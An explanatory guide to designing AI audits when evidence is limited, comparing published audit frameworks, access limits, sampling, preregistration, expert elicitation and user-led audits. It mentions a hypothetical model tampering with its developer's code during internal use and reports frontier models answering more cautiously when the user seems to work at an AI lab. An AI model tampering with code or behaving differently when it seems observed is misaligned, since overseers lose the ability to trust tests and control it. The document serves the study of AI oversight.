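# How to design AI audit procedures that are feasible and effective when evidence is limited

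## What an AI audit is and why its evidence is limited

An AI audit is a systematic, independent process of obtaining and evaluating evidence about an AI system, or the organisation behind it, and reporting the result. This definition follows *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023). Auditing is much older than AI. Accountants check a company's books and safety inspectors check its factories, so that people who cannot inspect them get a judgement from someone who has. AI auditors might check whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly, whether a chatbot helps people build weapons, or whether a developer runs the safety tests it has promised.

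Audits of this kind already happen. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of companies that use AI to inform employment decisions. Some companies commission audits from firms such as PwC and Deloitte to reduce their own risks. Outsiders also audit systems without being asked. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which audited an algorithm that the US justice system used to predict reoffending and found racial bias against defendants of colour. The developers of the most capable systems are now under pressure too. In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary, and the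 auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### The parts of an audit

Suppose a developer has published a policy that its staff will test each new model, before release, for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. An insurer wants to know whether the developer follows the policy and hires an outside firm to find out. The firm is the auditor, the developer is the auditee, and the insurer, which commissioned the work, is the audit client. A developer that commissions its own audit is both client and auditee. The policy is the criterion, meaning the standard, rule or claim against which the auditor judges the evidence.

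Most of this vocabulary comes from audits of ordinary organisations. The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines audit evidence as records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the criteria and can be verified. In the example, that means dated test logs, the release calendar, and perhaps an engineer's account of what happened. The auditor compares this evidence with the criterion to produce findings, such as that the tests for one of the six releases ran a week after the model went on sale. The auditor then weighs all the findings against the purpose of the audit to reach an overall conclusion, and reports it to the people who rely on it. Here that is the insurer, but it could also be customers, investors, a regulator or the public.

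Those people will never see the test logs. The conclusion gives them assurance, meaning justified confidence, and the level of assurance depends on how much the auditor checked rather than took on trust.

A model evaluation, in which testers give a model a set of tasks and score what it does, is one source of evidence for an audit, though people often call the evaluation itself an audit. In the example, the weapons test's score doesn't show whether staff tested the version that customers received, whether they reran the test until they liked the result, or whether anyone with the power to delay the release read it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation operating it, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. They describe a frontier AI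 audit as involving both.

Their definition of an audit is stricter than that of Mökander and colleagues. They define "frontier" AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, and "frontier AI auditing" as rigorous work by outsiders with deep, secure access to non-public information. They concluded that frontier AI auditing, by this definition, did not exist at the end of 2025, though they count one review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels. In that review, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined a risk report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. So people who say AI audits are common and people who say there are none may be using different definitions.

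Certification offers more than an audit. ISO describes it as an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. Certification is therefore possible only once someone has written those requirements, whereas an auditor can look for hazards and report them without any. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, and Verma and colleagues describe how "notified bodies", independent organisations that member states designate, check some of those systems for compliance.

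Standards for auditing frontier AI models are not yet settled. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies to check whether a promised slowdown in development was real. Days later, Krywko wrote in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard existed for what a rigorous audit involves. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that Amodei's reading of the task was "extremely naive". One of Chiodo's immediate concerns was what an auditor would need access to. Brundage and colleagues are a little more hopeful, calling the standards nascent but quickly evolving.

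### Kinds of audit

Mökander and colleagues collect several distinctions that auditors use to classify their work. A compliance audit checks the auditee against existing rules, while in a risk audit, auditors ask open-ended questions about how a system works and what could go wrong. Internal audits are carried out by the organisation's own staff and external audits by outsiders. A governance audit examines the organisation's procedures, incentives and division of responsibility, whereas a technology audit examines the system itself. An audit before release can stop a harm before it reaches anyone, and one after release can use evidence of how the system behaves with real users. A one-off audit assesses the system at a single point in time, while a continuous audit tracks its performance.

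An audit combines one type from each pair. The insurer's audit is an external compliance audit of governance, done once, after release. A developer could pass it perfectly with a worthless weapons test, because the policy required a test and the developer ran one. A risk audit might catch that. Each choice has a drawback like this. Internal auditors, for instance, see far more than outsiders do, but they are more likely to collude with the people they are checking.

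### Feasible and effective

An audit procedure specifies what the auditor examines, when, with what evidence and against which criteria. It is feasible if an auditor can carry it out with the access, skills, time and money available. ISO's guidelines place a step for determining feasibility right after the first contact with the auditee.

An audit procedure is effective if it is likely to find the problems its designers had in mind and to get someone to deal with them. Accurate findings do not always lead to action. Mökander and colleagues point out that managers may ignore recommendations that threaten their business interests when no third party holds them to account.

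An audit procedure can easily be feasible without being effective, or the reverse. Suppose a developer uses a new model inside the company for months before selling it, and the worry is that the model has tampered with the company's own code. An auditor with an ordinary customer account could send the public version a thousand prompts in an afternoon, but this would be almost useless for detecting tampering that happened inside the company. The auditor would probably uncover the tampering by reading every log of the model's internal activity, interviewing everyone who worked with it, and independently establishing that nobody had altered the logs, but no auditor today could expect the permission or the time to do all this. Brundage and colleagues similarly conclude that audits at the top of their scale, which are strong enough to rule out serious deception by the auditee, are not yet technically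 or organisationally feasible. Designing a procedure mostly means deciding what to give up between these two extremes.

### Five limits on the evidence

The auditee controls most of what the auditor wants to see. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators could only send a model inputs and read its outputs, much as an ordinary user does. The few with deeper access usually had it under confidential, one-off contracts, and developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders until recently often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. They therefore missed anything that went wrong while the company was using earlier versions internally, and they learned little about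 the controls around the model. Apollo, which tests AI systems for safety, has an interest in this argument because it is working towards becoming an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor who works within the company with access close to that of its staff). The argument still seems right, because evaluators can't find faults in versions they haven't seen.

This limit is loosening. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. This evidence is one developer's recent account of a single arrangement.

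Giving auditors more access doesn't always give them more evidence. Chiodo told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors need access to people above all. He also thinks an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team, since it cannot audit a role it doesn't understand. Access also can't help when the documents don't exist, as is sometimes the case. Verma and colleagues report that developers in a fast-moving industry tend to regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, which leaves gaps in the record.

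Even with full access, an auditor can examine only a small sample of what a system might do. All auditors work from samples because, as the 2018 edition of the ISO guidelines explains, an audit has finite time and resources. The guidelines add that confidence in the conclusion depends on the sampling. An accountant can usually find out how many invoices there are and sample them at random, but nobody has a list of the uses of a general-purpose model. One company trains it, thousands of others adapt it, and their customers use it in ways none of those companies anticipated. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-society group, lists this among the field's open problems: it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system in different settings, and experts agree little on which risks matter most. A clean result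 therefore covers only the uses the auditor tried, and the auditor has to give a further argument for extending it to others.

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the property it claims to measure, and the Center for Democracy and Technology calls evaluations that reliably do so "notoriously difficult" to construct. If the test questions were in the model's training data, for example, a high score may reflect memory rather than skill. Brundage and colleagues list this problem, known as contamination, among the weaknesses of current benchmarks. Models may also behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. Krywko reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and varied only the user's apparent identity. Frontier models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but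 they suggest that tests run by AI researchers may not show exactly how models behave with other users.

Other properties are hard to measure because people disagree about how to define them. Mökander and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several mutually exclusive formal definitions. A hiring tool could pass under one definition and fail under another, and further testing would not resolve the conflict. The auditor, or whoever sets the criterion, has to choose a definition and defend it.

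Even a sound audit conclusion can become outdated, because developers adjust the model and the software around it, and users change their habits. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They also found that companies frequently update their systems without giving outside assessors access to reassess them. Financial audits stay accurate longer because last year's accounts don't change. An AI audit report may describe a system that is no longer in use, and a reader can't tell from the report alone.

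The last limit is that few studies have examined whether audits work. In 2023, Mökander and colleagues wrote that empirical research had not yet shown that the proposed mechanisms for governing language models, including auditing, were effective and feasible. There is some evidence that outside testing helps. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers then addressed before release. These cases don't show how many problems the testers missed, or whether the companies' own staff would have found the same ones soon afterwards.

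Other industries have longer records of auditing, with mixed results. Aviation has a strong safety record under close outside scrutiny, but aircraft checks operate alongside incident reporting and, in some cases, criminal liability, so it is hard to say how much the checks contribute. Financial auditing is the most developed practice, yet Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

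This gap in the research is mainly a problem for the people who design audits. An auditor with poor access at least knows what is missing and can report it, but a designer choosing between two procedures usually has no record of how either one performed and must justify the choice some other way. Mökander and colleagues reasoned from the strengths and weaknesses of existing kinds of audit, asking which would still work for a large language model.

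## Assembling a procedure from existing ones

Mökander and colleagues describe their method in an appendix, where they call designing audits for language models "an art, not a science". They took five steps: collecting existing audit procedures, breaking them into parts, working out which parts would fail on a language model, choosing a small set that would cover the risks, and checking the draft with people who know the field. They say the steps overlapped and call presenting them in sequence "a gross simplification".

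The method is based on pragmatism, the philosophical tradition of judging ideas by their practical consequences. An audit designer following it compares options by how well each would help identify and manage the risks of language models. The designer also has to give an answer that someone can act on. If every existing procedure falls short, that means proposing a new one, even without a guarantee that it will be the best.

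This premise suits a field with little evidence because the designer can recommend a procedure before the evidence arrives. But it also means that a design has to be judged by its outcomes, which the designer doesn't have yet. Mökander's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, which retells the method, treats effectiveness as impossible to quantify, so designers have to use judgement to compare two procedures.

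### From 126 documents to seven claims

Mökander and colleagues searched five academic databases for existing procedures. Their search combined a word for auditing or assessment, a property (fairness, truthfulness, transparency or robustness), and a term such as "language models" or "algorithms". They also followed citations from the papers they had already included to find audit procedures written by companies, governments and industry associations. In total, they found 126 documents. The search terms limit which procedures a designer can reuse. Security and dangerous capabilities were not among the properties, so procedures for those risks could be included only if they matched another term or were found through a citation.

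The team then sorted the procedures by whether they assess risk or compliance, are internal or external, and take place before or after release. It also distinguished functionality audits, which examine a system's purpose; code audits, which examine how it works; and impact audits, which examine its effects on people and their surroundings. Taking one option from each distinction gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 kinds of audit. A procedure can combine several kinds, and 24 kinds allow more than 16 million combinations. That is too many to compare, so the remaining steps mostly reduce the number.

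The team began the cutting with a gap analysis, which compared the abilities of existing audits against the features of language models that cause trouble: people adapt a single model to many uses, models show abilities one wouldn't expect from their parts, and some models continue to learn. For example, a functionality audit starts from a system's purpose, but a general-purpose model doesn't have a definite one. An impact audit needs effects to observe, and an unreleased model has hardly any.

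The analysis led to these claims about audits of language models:

1. Audits that check only compliance are unlikely to give adequate assurance.
2. External audits are necessary.
3. Developers and independent auditors have to collaborate actively.
4. A procedure needs both governance audits and technology audits.
5. Technology audits need significant changes before they can identify the risks of language models.
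6. Audits of the model itself, separate from any application, will play a key role in finding and communicating its limits.
7. A procedure needs some continuous auditing after release.

The appendix mentions six claims, but the body of the paper defends these seven, and Mökander also gives seven in his thesis. The "six" is probably left over from an earlier draft.

The case against compliance-only audits rested partly on a lack of standards in 2023. Legislators have since written some, but the case still looks sound. Brundage and colleagues compared four categories of risk with recent rules and found that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave out one of them, which includes emotional dependence on AI systems. An auditor who checked a developer only against those two laws would have no reason to look for risks in that category.

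The case for external audits is that managers can ignore internal auditors, and strong competition between developers makes this more tempting. Brundage and colleagues agree that a company's internal auditors aren't independent enough to give credible assurance by themselves. This shows that internal audits are not enough, but not that an external auditor with much worse access would find more.

The claim about collaboration is too strong, but an auditor does seem to need the developer's help when the evidence is inside the company, as it is for training data or internal decisions. Mökander and colleagues distinguish collaborative audits from adversarial ones, in which outsiders test a system without privileged access, and cite earlier research that audits work best when the two sides cooperate. But they also describe a study which found that commercial software for classifying faces by gender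 was less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The companies quickly improved their systems after the study was published, apparently because of the publicity rather than any collaboration. An auditor who has the developer's help can still test a system aggressively. Brundage and colleagues point to penetration testing, in which companies hire people to attack their computer systems and then work with them to fix the weaknesses.

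The claim that auditors should combine governance and technology audits is the easiest to defend, because each finds things the other misses. Testing a finished model will rarely show whether the developer had permission to use its training data, and reading the developer's policies won't show what the model can do.

The claim that technology audits need "significant modifications" is hard to test because almost any change would satisfy it. The claim about model audits is more substantive. A developer can't foresee every application, but if an auditor finds a fault in the model, the developer can fix it before thousands of applications inherit it. Mökander and colleagues acknowledge that model audits also have limits. What counts as unjust discrimination depends on the setting and the jurisdiction, so an auditor can say little about it without knowing how someone will use the model.

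A good reason to audit continuously is that developers keep changing the software around a model. Brundage and colleagues note that a new tool or a looser output filter can alter the risk by itself. The paper that calls for continuous auditing gives as one reason that some models keep learning after release. This reason is weak because a model stops updating once its developer has frozen it, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote.

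Most of the claims are plausible as minimum requirements, but an audit can satisfy all seven and still find almost nothing. For example, an outside firm could satisfy them by reading a developer's policies, asking some open-ended questions about risk, running one slightly modified benchmark with the developer's help, and then counting customer complaints every week.

### Choosing the smallest set

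Mökander and colleagues next looked for the smallest set of audit activities that satisfied their claims. The activities had to be feasible, worth their cost, and together sufficient to identify the full range of risks from language models. The team accepted that some redundancy is valuable in safety engineering, but wanted to limit it, arguing that too much blurs responsibilities and uses resources that would do more good elsewhere.

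The paper has no worked example of this step, so this one uses invented numbers. A designer is worried about four risks: that the developer sourced its training data improperly, that the model has a dangerous capability, that customers use it to discriminate, and that its behaviour drifts after release. The designer has five procedures available, with costs in arbitrary units.

| Procedure | Cost | Risks it covers |
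|---|---|---|
| Governance review | 4 | Data sourcing |
| Model tests | 5 | Dangerous capability |
| Impact audit | 3 | Discriminatory use |
| Continuous monitoring | 3 | Discriminatory use, drift after release |
| Full inspection | 14 | All four |

Without the full inspection, only the governance review covers data sourcing, only the model tests cover dangerous capability, and only monitoring covers drift. The designer therefore needs all three, at a cost of 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Monitoring also covers discriminatory use, so the impact audit is unnecessary. The full inspection costs 14, so combining the three is the cheapest way to cover everything.

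Now suppose that monitoring misses discriminatory use, perhaps because it records a hiring tool's recommendations but not the applicants' ethnicity. The designer then has to put the impact audit back, which brings the piecemeal set to 15 and makes the full inspection the better choice, even though none of the individual costs changed. The best design depends on whether monitoring detects discrimination, and nobody has measured this for the audits that designers are choosing between.

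The costs are uncertain as well. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that the lightest audits they describe could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the deepest several million dollars a year. An error within that first range could easily change which audit is the better choice. In the example, full inspection would also become the better choice if the governance review cost 7 instead of 4.

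The table also treats detection as all or nothing, but real audits catch only some cases. Suppose monitoring catches 60% of discriminatory uses and the impact audit catches 80%. If their misses are independent, the two together miss 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% and catch 92%. If monitoring catches only cases that the impact audit would have caught anyway, the two together catch 80%. Either way, adding the impact audit greatly improves on monitoring alone, but a designer who asked only whether each risk was "covered" would have discarded it as redundant.

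Mökander and colleagues decided by argument, without published costs or detection rates, to audit the developer, the model and the applications built on it. They explain one of the trade-offs they made, which was to leave out governance audits of the companies that build applications. So many scattered companies build on each model that they decided these audits would be difficult to carry out. That is sensible, but the risk the audits would have addressed remains.

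### Checking the draft

Finally, the team tested the draft against other people's knowledge by conducting more than 20 semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer prepares questions but can follow up on the answers. The interviewees included researchers, professional auditors, policymakers and developers at frontier AI companies. Mökander describes different checks in his thesis. He compared the draft with two existing frameworks, one from the US standards agency NIST and one from ISACA, an association of IT auditors, and brought in co-authors from computer science, law and philosophy.

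Checks like these are good for finding impractical requirements. A professional auditor can say that no developer would hand over a particular record, or that a task would take months. The interviewees were much less able to judge whether the complete procedure would find the problems it is meant to find, since none of them had seen anyone use it. The appendix also doesn't describe what the interviews changed, so readers can't tell how demanding this check was. Whether reviews and consultation improve audits is a separate empirical question.

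### Borrowing from safety-critical industries

A designer could also start with industries with good safety records. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, did this to design an audit that a company's own staff carry out before launching a product. They cite aviation, which has about one commercial airline accident for every two million flights.

"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" borrows three tools from aerospace. Checklists remind designers of important questions and past failures. Traceability means tracking how each part of a design relates to the requirements behind it. In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the foreseeable ways a design could fail so they can prevent or prepare for them. The paper also borrows the medical device industry's design history file, a record of every stage of development that shows whether the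 maker followed the required controls. It takes from finance the example of internal auditors with unrestricted access to people and records.

The resulting framework has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Raji and colleagues illustrate them with a fictional consultancy that has adopted five ethical principles. One of its clients wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles.

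During scoping, the auditors find out what the product is for and whom it might harm. During mapping, they work out who is responsible for what, interview the people involved and begin the FMEA. Here they notice that the booth may fail people who express emotion differently, including some autistic people. Next they collect the "artifacts", which are documents about the data, the model and the development process. If a document is missing, they may be able to make the product team write it, or they can write it themselves. The documents for the booth show that about 78% of the faces in the training data are of people aged 45 or under.

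In the testing stage, the auditors try inputs that might trigger the failures on their list, then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a plan with the engineers. The plan might include retraining the model on more diverse faces and asking customers for permission before the model controls the camera. A second fictional client wants a tool to screen for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead, so the same process might lead the company to cancel the project.

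This framework specifies what auditors do, and in what order, much more precisely than the seven claims do. Its tests also have a rationale, because auditors look for failures that someone already had reason to expect. But they may never test for a failure that nobody thought of.

Both clients in Raji and colleagues' examples are fictional, so it is hard to accept their description of the procedure as "validated". The examples show how a team could complete each stage, but they don't show that the stages uncover real faults. Using aviation's tools also doesn't give AI aviation's safety record, which depends on more than checks. Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier use of FMEA on the ethical risks of large-scale AI products. They also warn that AI developers work faster and document less than companies in the industries the tools come from, and may never have written down the requirements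 an auditor would want to trace. Engineers will also want to know how close to equal a system's performance must be across groups, but the framework leaves others to set that threshold.

Raji and colleagues disagree most with the seven claims over who should do the auditing. They chose internal auditors, who have better access, and they admit the conflict of interest. The two designs still fit together reasonably well, because internal auditors can create records during development that would not otherwise exist, and external auditors can then examine them.

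### Starting from principles

Brundage and colleagues began with the question of what a mature audit system would look like. They answered with eight principles:

1. Audits should cover intentional misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harms that emerge from how people interact with AI, such as addiction.
2. Auditors should assess the whole company and not just individual models.
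3. Every audit should state its level of assurance, so that readers know how far to trust it.
4. Access should be deep enough for the auditor to reach a conclusion and secure enough to protect the company's secrets.
5. Monitoring should continue as systems change, and a conclusion should lapse when its assumptions no longer hold.
6. Auditors should be independent experts.
7. The process should be rigorous and traceable, but auditors should be free to choose their methods and to widen their enquiries.
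8. Reports should be clear about their scope, conclusions and reasoning.

The principles draw on food safety, consumer product testing, safety-critical engineering, penetration testing and financial auditing, and on a survey of how outsiders were assessing frontier AI at the end of 2025. Failures in those industries were as useful as successes. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, show the risk of letting companies certify their own work.

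Mökander and colleagues wanted the smallest sufficient set, but this vision is "deliberately ambitious", and parts of it need technology that doesn't exist yet. It is therefore more useful for deciding what to research than for designing an audit on a tight budget. In the four-risk example, a designer with only 10 units could cover three of the risks but would have to drop either data sourcing or dangerous capability. Neither the eight principles nor the seven claims show which to drop. The ranking by likelihood and severity in Raji and colleagues would at least give the designer a way to choose.

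Unlike the other two teams, Brundage and colleagues checked their list of risks against real events. They reviewed the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Their four categories covered all of them except incidents that didn't involve frontier AI, such as those with Waymo's self-driving cars, and incidents that caused no very significant harm, such as made-up citations in a book about machine learning. This is decent evidence that the categories include the harms people have reported so far, but it is no evidence that an audit would have caught those harms beforehand. A database of past incidents also can't contain a kind of disaster that hasn't happened.

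The eight principles and the seven claims agree on much. Both call for external auditors, privileged access, attention to the organisation as well as its technology, and continued checks after release. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be, because people who read the same literature and each other's drafts tend to agree whether or not they are right. Brundage and colleagues list internal audit frameworks and layered approaches among the work they built on, and Mökander and colleagues thank Markus Anderljung, who later co-wrote the eight principles, for comments on their manuscript.

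### Is the smallest set sufficient?

The most serious objection to the five-step method is that its activities were argued to be "jointly sufficient" but this was never tested. Argument works much better for showing that something is necessary. A designer can show that governance audits are necessary by finding one risk that every other audit would miss. Showing sufficiency is harder because the designer has to rule out any important risk getting past the whole set, including risks that nobody has thought of.

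Mökander and colleagues started from a published list of more than 20 risks and concede that their procedure doesn't capture all of them. For instance, it doesn't address language models replacing translators and copywriters. They argue that political and social reform is a better response to lost jobs than an audit. That seems right, but it weakens the claim that the set is sufficient. If the set is sufficient only for risks that audits can address, the claim is nearly circular.

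For the thesis's field research, Mökander spent 12 months observing the drug company AstraZeneca, which also funded his studentship, as it prepared for and went through an ethics-based audit in 2021. The audit assessed one company's use of AI against the company's own principles, and it took place before he and his colleagues had published their procedure for language models, so it couldn't show whether that procedure was sufficient.

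In fairness, no results were pending when the paper proposed its design, and it says that others will need to revise the design as technology and regulation change. Nobody had tested the internal framework or the eight principles as a whole either, so the objection doesn't favour them over this design. A designer who has to choose can reasonably begin with any of the three.

The objection does weaken the case for making the set as small as possible. Removing overlap is safe only if the designer is confident about what each remaining procedure detects. In the set that costs 12, every procedure is the only protection against at least one risk, so if one fails, no other check will catch what it missed. Brundage and colleagues argue for overlap, drawing on food safety and aviation, where inspectors check at several stages so that one can catch what another missed. For 3 more units, the designer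 could keep the impact audit as a backup for monitoring. This is probably worth the cost, since there are no measurements of how well monitoring works, unless the full inspection at 14 finds everything it is supposed to.

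## What earlier work and stakeholders add to rigour

Without measurements of how well an audit procedure detects problems, designers can't prove that it is the best one available. They can still make particular mistakes less likely by reading earlier work and talking to stakeholders, though each of these checks will miss some errors. Earlier work describes failures that designers can avoid repeating. People who carry out audits can point out requirements nobody can meet, and people who live with the systems can point out harms the design team hasn't thought of.

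### Searching earlier work

In a systematic review, the reviewers write down their question, search terms and rules for including a document before they start reading. They produce a catalogue of existing methods and results, and a record that lets others repeat the search. The written rules make it harder for them to collect only the studies they already knew or liked.

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, used a more flexible search to collect 390 tools for AI auditing, from software to checklists. They began with 148, sorted them into categories, and searched Google and GitHub for more in the categories with few tools until they found no new kinds. They took some search terms from tools they had already found and revised the categories as they went. A search like this can find kinds of tool that the searchers didn't know to look for, though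 it is harder for others to repeat exactly. The collection included 75 statements of principle, but only 6 methods for setting standards together with affected people and 2 tools that helped auditors communicate their results. A designer who looked only at popular tools would probably have missed these gaps.

A search that stops finding new tools may only have exhausted the places searched. Most of the tools the team found were in English and came from Western organisations. The team then tried translated queries and search engines such as Baidu. It found no additional tools, but sensibly concluded that its method had probably missed some.

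Inclusion rules also create blind spots. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a systematic review of algorithm audits, focused on public accountability and so left out user studies and several audits of non-public algorithms. Some of the excluded audits had found age discrimination in software that rates the sentiment of a text. A designer who listed harms only from the included audits might have missed this one. Reviewers can reduce this problem by publishing what they excluded, as they did here, so that others can check it.

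Designers of AI audits can also draw on empirical research into other kinds of audit. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) argues that policymakers had neglected this research, which documents what happens when auditees choose and pay their auditors, or when auditors struggle to get access. Those problems don't depend on the technology, so the lessons should carry over to AI better than, for example, an accountant's sampling method.

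### Reusing instruments and repeating results

An auditor who reuses a test or questionnaire can learn from the bugs that earlier users found and compare results with theirs. Such reuse was rare in 2022. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock and colleagues (2022) surveyed 152 people, of whom 56 had taken part in an audit. Only 7% of the auditors said they used a standardised framework and set of tools. In 2025, Verma and colleagues still contrasted AI auditing with finance and healthcare, where auditors have established tools and metrics.

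An instrument's popularity is a poor guide to whether it works. Among the performance analysis tools that Ojewale and colleagues found on GitHub, the most popular was SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. They cite critics who argue that people easily misuse these estimates, although official guidance often recommends such tools. Before reusing an instrument, a designer should find out who tested it, on what kind of system, and whether it measured the property the new audit is about.

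A recent bias audit shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of reusing an earlier method. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that earlier researchers had tried on a few hand-written scenarios. The auditors create 20 personas from each demographic group, have a language model play each persona as it chooses between two actions, and compare the groups' choices. If 16 of the 20 personas in one group and 6 of the 20 in another choose the first action, the disparity is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

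The team generated scenarios from the American Time Use Survey, which classifies Americans' daily activities, instead of writing them about settings they considered important. They found 506 scenarios with statistically significant disparities, including ones about ordering lunch and attending a fishing tournament. But they kept the earlier study's three dimensions (race, gender identity and political ideology) so that the results would be comparable, which left age and disability out of the audit.

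Replication means repeating an audit from its description to see whether the finding holds. It can catch mistakes, chance results and findings that depend on one auditor's judgement. With AI systems, a failed replication is hard to interpret, because the first auditor may have made a mistake or the developer may have changed the model since. Auditors therefore need to record the exact model version, prompts and settings. Even a successful replication can repeat the original error, such as a score inflated because the test questions were in the model's training data.

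### Fixing the criteria in advance

To preregister an audit, the auditor files a dated plan that states what to test, how to score it and what will count as a problem. Suppose the audit checks whether a developer tested each model before release. An auditor who reads the logs first may be tempted to accept a test completed the morning after release as close enough, which is harder to do when the plan already sets the rule.

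The bias audit shows how much the number of attempts can matter. Alexander and colleagues could replace a scenario up to three times if it produced no significant disparity. With a 5% threshold for significance and no real bias, four independent attempts have up to a 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm, which would mean about 150 false alarms across the 804 combinations of activity and demographic dimension that the team tested. The team found far more cases than that, so chance can't explain most of them, though some may well be noise. Readers can work this out only because the team disclosed its procedure. The team also warned that its collection of cases doesn't show how common bias is.

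*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) suggests applying the same idea to developers, who would predict a model's capabilities before training it. Auditors would then compare the finished model with the predictions. If the model can do much more than its developer expected, that is a reason to worry about how well the developer understands it, even if it passes every individual test.

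An audit plan can lock in a bad criterion. It also conflicts with the principle, which Brundage and colleagues defend, that auditors should be free to widen their enquiries. A reasonable compromise is to follow unexpected leads but report them separately from the planned tests and check them on fresh evidence. If the auditee could use the plan to prepare, the auditor can leave it with a third party until the audit ends.

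Publishing the method afterwards lets outsiders look for mistakes. In the 2022 survey, 82% of respondents favoured some disclosure, but when Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, only seven provided any documentation and four linked to results. Several said client confidentiality prevented disclosure.

### Interviews and expert elicitation

Interviews can uncover practical knowledge that nobody has written down. Ojewale and colleagues held 27 semi-structured interviews with 35 practitioners. One journalist told them that inside access "can actually be a trap", because a company controls what its guests see, and that analysing outputs from outside often reveals more. This usefully challenges the procedures in the previous section, which treat privileged access as close to essential.

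The usual weakness of stakeholder interviews is that the interviewees come from the same circles. Ojewale's team recruited through its own professional networks and referrals, and interviewed people only in North America and Europe. Interviewees may also share interests. In the 2022 survey, 95% of respondents wanted the law to require AI audits, while formal accreditation of auditors was among their lowest priorities. People who work in or around auditing stand to gain from more audits, and auditors would bear the burden of accreditation. They may still be right, since accreditation could shut out journalists and community groups, but their interests make the 95% figure weaker evidence than it looks. A designer can compensate by interviewing people whose interests conflict and by giving extra weight to admissions that go against the speaker's own interests.

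Checking what people say against records also helps. Of 46 auditors who answered the question, 19 (41%) told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that involving the people most at risk was critical to their work, but only two linked to documentation of having done so. Confidentiality may explain some of the difference, but the survey couldn't establish how much. The team let interviewees check their transcripts, which corrects misquotations but doesn't stop people from describing their own work too favourably.

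The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, gathers expert judgements in rounds. The experts answer a questionnaire separately. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts answer again. They stop after a fixed number of rounds or when the answers settle. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to the most senior person, and exchanging reasons lets the experts correct each other's misunderstandings.

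For example, suppose five experts estimate what share of skipped safety tests a governance review would uncover, and they answer 20%, 25%, 30%, 80% and 85%. Their explanations show that the two experts with high estimates assumed the auditor would see the original logs, while the others assumed summaries. In the next round, the facilitator asks about each situation separately, and the answers cluster near 80% with logs and 25% with summaries. Averaging the first round would have given 48%, which was not close to any expert's estimate.

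The designer now knows that access to logs is worth arguing for. But the 80% agreement still reflects opinions about a procedure that perhaps none of the experts has seen in use, and answers can also converge because people get tired of disagreeing.

### Audits led by users and affected groups

Experts test only for the problems that occur to them, and people who use a system every day may know of others. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that let people without technical training audit software that flags toxic comments. Each user labelled a small number of comments. The tool used other people's labels to predict how that user would judge the rest, and highlighted comments where the user was likely to disagree with the software so that they could investigate.

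The 17 participants found problems that formal audits had already identified, which suggests the approach can detect real faults. They also raised less familiar problems, such as the software missing veiled forms of hate and flagging slurs that marginalised groups had reclaimed. The approach probably works less well for a user whose views differ from those of everyone in the existing data, because there is little relevant data to base the predictions on. This is unfortunate because unusual perspectives are a major reason for asking users.

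Large crowds can help auditors decide what to investigate. Alexander and colleagues showed 500 US adults pairs of cases from a set of 306 and asked which case in each pair deserved a review more. The researchers used the 8,010 choices to estimate a ranking of the cases. Participants favoured cases with high stakes or broad relevance, and cases in which every persona in a group made the same choice. The size of the disparity, which many formal audits rely on, influenced them less.

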